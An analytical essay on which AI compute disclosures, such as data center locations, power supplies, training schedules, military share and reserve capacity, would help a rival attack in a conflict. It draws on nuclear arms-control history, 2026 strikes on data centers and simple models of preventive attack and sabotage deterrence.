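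A fact isn't new if the rival already gets it from satellites or spies, however much harm the rival could do with it. The test of action counts only actions that could change the outcome of a conflict, such as an attack or a decision to start a war that the rival would otherwise have avoided. This test is stricter than the rule for the value of information, which counts any decision a figure might improve, such as how many export control officers to hire.

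To be useful in a conflict, a disclosed fact must stay true until the rival has received it and prepared to act on it. If a state reports a figure three months late and the rival needs four months to prepare, the figure must still be roughly right seven months after the date it describes. A data center's address easily stays the same for that long, but its workload does not.

The table applies the tests to data that the United States and China might give each other. The entries are judgments that assume the data is accurate.

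| Disclosure | New to the rival? | Can the rival act on it? | How long does it stay true? | Decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of large sites | Mostly not | Yes | Years | Only for hidden or classified sites |
| Details of a site's power supply | Partly | Yes | Years | Yes |
| Total compute stock | Partly | Only indirectly | Months | Only if it reveals a severe shortage |
| Schedule of a coming training run | Yes | Yes | Until the run ends | Possibly, for a few months |
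| Growth rate | Partly | Only through slow preparations | About a year | No |
| Military share, whole country | Yes | Barely | Months | No |
| Military share, site by site | Yes | Yes | Months to years | Yes |
| Reserve capacity | Mostly | Yes, in deciding whether to fight | Months to years | Possibly |

### Locations and power supplies

A rival with the address of every large data center could attack any of them, and the addresses would stay correct for years. But most of the addresses would not be new to the rival. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, large AI data centers should be easy to verify because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. Epoch AI followed the construction of Horinger building by building from public sources. But its tracker of individual sites covers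 less than half of the world's AI compute, so an inventory could still add small sites, classified sites and any that a state has hidden. The address of one of those could be new to the rival, useful in an attack and correct for years.

Details of a site's power supply are more dangerous. Analysts can estimate from satellite images how much power a site can use, but they can learn much less about its plans for an outage, which may not change for years. Monitors have little need to know those plans. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that uses power meters, among other sensors, to check that declared work accounts for all of a data center's computing. Meter readings don't show how a site would keep running in an emergency, so an agreement could require the readings without requiring the site to disclose its outage plans.

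Baker and colleagues consider declarations of who owns AI compute less sensitive than declarations of how the owners use it. In their scheme, a declaration of use would contain a developer's most valuable secrets, including the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), its training data and its code. They therefore propose that developers submit this declaration through technology that lets the monitor test the contents without seeing them. A list of data centers would be less directly useful to a competitor or an adversary, though the same technology could protect that too.

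This ranking depends on what a declaration of use contains. The declarations in Daley's agreement give a run's size, site and dates but no weights or code, so a thief would gain little from them. An enemy planning an attack might gain more from such a declaration than from a list of sites, because it shows when a site will be doing something important. Ownership data is therefore less sensitive if the main fear is theft, but not necessarily if it is war.

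Baker and colleagues accept that an adversary could in theory use a list of sites to choose military targets. They answer that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that deterrence and physical shielding could reduce the danger. But their own discussion of enforcement shows that the danger is more than theoretical. They note that knowing where clusters are could help states enforce an agreement, and they list cyberattacks and physical attacks among the possible responses to a serious violation. Ideally, the threat of these attacks would deter violations and none would be carried out. But a state that signed such an agreement would still be giving its rival locations that make the attacks easier.

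### The comparison with nuclear bases

According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Washington and Moscow shared the locations of their nuclear bases so that each could verify the other's compliance with the INF Treaty, START and New START. Nearly all states have also disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, states found the risks of disclosure manageable.

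The superpowers could share these locations partly because neither side's survival depended on hiding its bases. Even if one side had destroyed every missile silo and airfield on the list, the other could still have retaliated from submarines at sea. Neither these agreements nor the 1988 one on missile launches required either side to say where those submarines were.

No part of a country's compute stock is as safe from attack as a submarine. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, the national security expert Connor Martin notes that data centers are large, immobile and mostly above ground. They are also expensive and slow to replace. Martin contrasts them with B-1 bombers, which the United States moved out of Britain in October 2026. A state can copy a model to many sites but still needs chips to run it.

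However, a state doesn't need data centers to retaliate for an attack on them. The United States and China could both respond with missiles even after losing every AI chip they had. The political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to change this, because an attacker could not test a disarming first strike in advance and the defender could use decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons, according to the editors' summary in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). If Fearon is right, the nuclear comparison is stronger than the vulnerability of data centers suggests, at least for an all-out attack by one nuclear power on another's territory.

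Deterrence is weaker against smaller attacks. Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the Kreps and colleagues collection, doubts that a state can credibly threaten severe retaliation for an attack that is limited or deniable. Deterrence also gives less protection to data centers in third countries. China would probably respond less forcefully to an attack on a Malaysian building where its developers rent chips than to one on Horinger. An inventory of foreign sites might therefore be more dangerous to disclose than a domestic one, and it would also be more likely to contain information the rival lacks.

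### Attacks on data centers in 2026

In March 2026, during the first days of the Iran war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed this within days, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and firefighting caused water damage. The guards, fences and cameras that data centers use to keep out intruders cannot stop a missile or a drone.

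The immediate disruption was limited. Amazon normally sets up its services so that other sites can take over if one fails, though an expert whom Chan quotes warned that losing several in the same area could leave too little capacity. The lasting damage was worse than it first appeared. In September, Amazon announced that it could not recover some data stored in the Emirates, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). By then, most customers had moved their work elsewhere.

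In July, Iran claimed that its Revolutionary Guard had destroyed Amazon's central site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon does not appear to have confirmed this, and Haranas, writing in September, mentions only the drone strikes in March.

Russia and Ukraine have attacked each other's data centers too. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones knocked out three belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes severe disruption to email, payments and navigation across Russia. The sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which use Nvidia A100 chips that Russia can't easily replace because of export controls. A few days later, Ukraine hit a data center that Russia's largest bank was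 building.

Neither Iran nor Ukraine had a verified inventory of the other side's chips, which supports the judgment that a rival usually already knows the addresses of large sites. The Ukrainian attacks also show that nuclear weapons don't reliably protect data centers once a war has begun, since Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and struck data centers in Russia, which has thousands. Because the two countries were already at war, the attacks don't show that anyone would strike a nuclear power's data centers in peacetime.

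The historian Phillips O'Brien (2026) predicts in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* that states will treat data centers as legitimate strategic targets from now on, and will attack them even in conflicts short of war. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes the attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war. Iran's security chief warned in October that Gulf data centers would be targets if fighting resumed, and the Emirates are reportedly reconsidering their plan for a giant AI campus.

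If these predictions are right, rivals will be able to act on more kinds of compute data. For instance, a list of the chip models at each site would show where a state keeps chips it could not replace, such as Nvidia chips in China. An agreement could avoid revealing these locations by having each state report chip models as national totals and letting inspectors check a random sample.

### Totals, growth rates and schedules

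A verified total of a state's compute would narrow a rival's estimate considerably, especially for China. But it is hard to name a military action that the total would make possible, since it doesn't show where the chips are. The total limits how many copies of a model the state can run, so a rival could use it to estimate how large a cyber campaign it might face, though the rival's war plans would probably be much the same for 2.8 million H100-equivalents as for 2.2 million. Compute is also growing so fast that the figure would be out of date within months.

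A total becomes more dangerous if it reveals a severe shortage. Coe and Vaynman recount that in 1932 the British Admiralty warned that some of the country's stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Ministers feared the effect on friends as well as enemies. Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help defend France against Germany, and inspections might have shown France that the promise was worth little.

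Verified data is unlikely to reveal a similar shortage of compute in the United States or China, since even by ChinaTalk's lowest estimate, China has far more chips than a large training run needs. A smaller state might have more to hide, particularly if it had promised computing capacity to its allies.

A growth rate is even less useful in a war, because the main response is to build more chips and data centers, which takes years. Britain's dreadnought program of 1909 was a response of this kind. But a growth rate can influence whether a rival wants to attack, since a state that expects to fall steadily further behind may prefer to fight sooner.

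The schedule of a coming training run, by contrast, would be almost entirely new to a rival, which can't get it from satellites. In the invented declaration used earlier, the rival knows for 90 days that a particular site is still training an important model. An attack in that period could delay the model. The schedule loses most of its military value when the run ends, because a later attack might not come in time to stop the owner from copying the model.

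Reporting a training run only afterwards would prevent a rival from using the report to attack the data center during the run, but the monitor would get no advance warning. It might be better to give the dates to both governments and the site only to a small group of inspectors. The rival would then know when a large run was coming but not which data center to attack. This would work only if the state had several sites big enough for the run and the inspectors kept the location secret.

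### The military share and the reserves

A state could report what share of its compute its armed forces and intelligence agencies use. No public source gives even a rough figure, so this would clearly be new information. But a rival could do little with a national figure of, say, 8%, because it would not know where the chips were or what they were used for. The share could also change quickly, since a ministry can rent more capacity or move work between sites.

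A breakdown by site would be far more dangerous, because it would pick out a few buildings from a long list. It might also help an attacker justify a strike. Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker may target an object only if the object contributes effectively to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. The Revolutionary Guard claimed that it had attacked Amazon because the company supported the American military. An attacker with a verified statement that a site did military work would no longer have to rely on its own allegation. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the legal questions that the Russian and Ukrainian attacks raise.

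A list of owners would not single out these buildings. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that a few cloud companies own most of the data centers outside China that can train large models, and that they rent much of this capacity to customers.

States could reduce the problem by keeping military work away from the sites that inspectors visit. Scher and Thiergart recommend against putting AI data centers on sensitive military installations, where inspections could leak other secrets, and think states could adopt such a rule within one to two years. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, go further and propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI, for instance by using different hardware. This would make agreements easier to verify and might protect civilian data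 centers in a war, but it could also make military data centers easier for an enemy to find.

Reserve capacity is the compute that a state could move to military use in an emergency. As an invented example, suppose a state holds 3 million H100-equivalents, of which 8% serve defense and intelligence, 7% are idle and 64% do research. If the government could take over the idle chips and half of the research chips, it could raise its military compute from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 1.41 million, nearly six times what a rival would expect if it knew only the military share. That could run almost 3 million copies of a model as large as Nesov guesses Opus 4 to be, up from about half a million.

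In the 1920s and 1930s, governments worried that rivals could turn their civilian aircraft industries to military use. According to Coe and Vaynman, governments could estimate how many warplanes a rival had, but not how many its civilian factories could produce in wartime. Air forces could also draft trained mechanics from civilian trades. Civilian and military capacity were hard to separate, which helped prevent any limit on air forces. Data centers might switch to military work faster than aircraft factories did, because the chips stay the same and only the programs change. But a ministry might not trust a commercial site with secret work, and companies that switched would lose customers.

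A rival would care about reserves because they could make a long war go differently from a short one. If it learned that its opponent had a small military share but a large reserve, it might decide not to fight, or it might attack sooner to try to win before the opponent could use the reserve. The reserve's total size might be fairly safe to reveal, but a mobilization plan with sites and dates would pass all three tests.

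### Why Iraq obstructed inspectors

Inspections can also threaten a government in ways unrelated to the weapons they are meant to find. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended these programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because Saddam Hussein feared for his government and his life.

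Saddam Hussein had good reason to fear that inspections would endanger his government. The United States was secretly helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed to see his palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them. They also needed to question staff of the Special Security Office, which was in charge of both hiding the weapons programs and managing his bodyguards. In recordings that American forces later captured, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the government.

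Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to palaces or to sites connected with the Special Security Office. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, though some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might be protecting the government. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not endangered Saddam, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive ones, and the two countries could have avoided the war.

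Their confidence in this explanation is questionable, since Iraq might also have resisted permanent inspections because it wanted to resume its programs. But the overlap between the sites Iraq closed and the places where Saddam was vulnerable is strong evidence for their explanation.

An AI data center might hold secrets of the same kind. A government that uses AI to watch dissidents or protect its leaders might run those systems at a site that inspectors need to visit. It would then have a reason to refuse the inspection even if it was honest about its chips and training runs. A rival that treated every refusal as a sign of cheating could repeat the American mistake. The parties could lower this risk by moving such systems elsewhere before inspections begin.

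States could also narrow the inspections, as the negotiators of the INF Treaty did. The United States first proposed that inspectors be allowed to visit any missile site at any time, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. It later asked for close inspection of only one production plant, using a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made there. Soviet leaders also changed their minds about inspections after concluding that their generals were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence. Some of what a state hides in its data centers may likewise be embarrassing rather than dangerous to reveal.

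### Knowledge of progress and preventive attack

A rival may attack a state that is no threat today because it fears what that state will become. In the 1990s, Fearon gave two reasons why states sometimes fight when a bargain would leave both better off. They may misjudge each other's strength, because each has private information and a motive to bluff. Or one may be growing stronger and unable to promise credibly that it won't exploit its strength later. Verified data can correct a misjudgment, but it can also confirm that the other side is about to pull ahead.

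A simple rule shows when each effect is likely. Suppose that a rival puts the chance that a state will soon gain a dominant lead in AI at *q*. The lead would cost the rival *L*, an attack would cost it *C*, and the attack would prevent the lead with probability *s*. The rival gains by attacking if

q × s × L > C

If *L* is 100, *C* is 30 and *s* is 0.6 (invented values), the rival would attack when *q* is above 50%. If a verified report on the state's progress would either lower *q* to 10% or raise it to 80%, its effect would depend on where the rival started. A rival that started at 60% would attack without the report, and the report would have a 29% chance of lowering *q* and preventing the attack. A rival that started at 40% would hold back without the report, but there would be a 43% chance that the report raised *q* and led it to attack.

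Disclosure is therefore most likely to prevent a war when the rival is already frightened and its fears are exaggerated, and most likely to cause one when the rival is complacent and the state really is about to pull ahead. A list of sites changes *s*, the chance that an attack succeeds, rather than *q*. If the list raised *s* from 0.6 to 0.9, the rival would attack whenever *q* was above 33%. The calmer rival would then attack without having learned anything about the state's progress.

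Mueller's strategies for averting attacks on AI projects include hiding or hardening facilities, so that an attack would probably fail, and offering transparency, so that the rival sees less need to attack. The rule suggests that a state can combine these by hiding the details that make an attack easier and showing evidence that its progress is less alarming than the rival fears. Mueller also warns that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Even if Fearon is right that AI won't make a disarming strike possible, a leader who thinks it will may attack to keep a rival from gaining that ability.

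Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro make a stronger case for openness. As Coe and Vaynman summarize their 2014 theory, a state arms, or its rival goes to war to stop it, only when the rival can't be sure whether the state is arming. If the rival could see everything, it could threaten punishment that was sure to follow, and the state would not start arming. Coe and Vaynman add that this uncertainty lasts only when the state can't safely allow inspections.

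AI fits this theory only partly. A state can decide not to start a nuclear weapons program, but neither the United States nor China would give up AI, because so much of their economies depends on it. So the rival would have to threaten to punish the state for crossing some line within an otherwise legal activity. Verified data on chips and training runs would also leave the rival uncertain about the state's methods, and therefore about how close the state is to a dominant lead.

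Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how openness and speed affect this risk, according to the Kreps and colleagues collection. Kreps thinks that a long period of uncertainty about rivals' AI would be especially dangerous, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage expects speed itself to cause accidents and conflict, and warns that a state might strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralizing its deterrent. Kreps's argument depends on transparency lasting through the competition that Brundage describes. Recent experience is mixed, since OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss curves but Anthropic also kept much of METR's evidence secret.

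### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the vulnerability of AI projects to sabotage as a way to keep the peace. They argued that if any state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, by methods ranging from cyberattacks to physical strikes, and that no state would try because every state would expect this. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

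Under this proposal, vulnerable data centers help keep the peace, because nobody could threaten a project that was completely safe from attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted data centers built away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. The proposed treaty on superintelligence deliberately does not require this, partly because data centers can probably be shut down without much harm to their surroundings.

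The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected that a state can deter a bid for dominance only if it can detect it in advance, and that progress in AI is hard to observe. A state might miss a breakthrough that needed little compute, or mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and attack it.

Anthropic's December 2026 disclosures support Arnold's view. A foreign government that relied on outside estimates and public models would probably have overestimated the compute behind most of that year's Claude models and underestimated the company's best one.

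False alarms could be common even with a fairly good warning system. Suppose a state has a 5% chance of making a bid for dominance in a given year, and its rival's warning system detects a real bid 90% of the time but gives a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. After an alarm, the chance of a real bid would be only 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. If the rival attacked after every alarm, about two out of three attacks would hit a project that was not part of a bid for dominance.

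Verified declarations could reduce these errors. If they cut the rate of false alarms from 10% to 2%, the chance that an alarm was real would rise substantially, to about 70%, but nearly a third of attacks would still be mistakes. A threat of sabotage also gives a state a reason to hide its most important project, which would make the declarations less reliable. The proposal therefore works best if states disclose facts that help a rival attack them, which they would be reluctant to do if they took the threat seriously.

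### The case for showing more

Plan A, the proposed agreement between the United States and China, would require much more openness than inventories and run declarations do. Nearly all AI research at the leading developers would become public, including training methods, code and experiments. The model weights and much of the training data would stay inside guarded data centers, where auditors from both countries could see how the chips were being used.

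The plan's designers give several reasons for disclosure. Outside experts could check whether the rules were working, and governments would not have to rely on the companies they regulate. A company would also gain less from a new method if its competitors saw it at once, so it would have less reason to race. Companies in other countries could keep up more easily. If this worked, it would also reduce the fear that one side will gain a dominant lead, which is the main motive for a preventive attack.

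Plan A's main weakness is that secret projects could also use the published methods. Plan A gives a very rough guess that about 67% of progress in methods would leak, compared with 14% if researchers and auditors had to stay inside a sealed site. It accepts this because it treats bad regulation as a greater danger than secret projects, and it would limit how quickly developers find new methods. Wide publication would also make a verified compute total reveal more than it does now. If both countries knew the same methods, a rival could more accurately estimate the most capable AI that the other's compute could produce. Plan A would concentrate research in a limited number of large campuses, which both auditors and attackers could easily find.

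A state may also want to reveal its strength because a secret capability can't deter anyone. The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long have studied how states decide whether to reveal hidden military capabilities. Showing what it can do gives a state influence over a rival, but the rival may then find a countermeasure. Revealing a capability is more attractive if the rival would find it hard to counter, or if the state has other capabilities it could use instead.

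By that standard, a large compute stock is a good thing to reveal. A rival that learns of 20 million H100-equivalents can't do much about them quickly, because building chip factories and power plants takes years. Revealing a secret method for training models more efficiently is a poor choice, since the rival can copy it. The United States would therefore have more to gain than China from publishing totals. Britain, with its empty stores, similarly had more to lose from inspections than a well-armed country would have had.

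China might still gain by showing that its AI could survive an attack. A rival would have less reason to attack if China could prove that it had enough spare chips, spread over enough sites, to keep its most important systems running after losing several sites. China could prove this with national figures that didn't name any sites.
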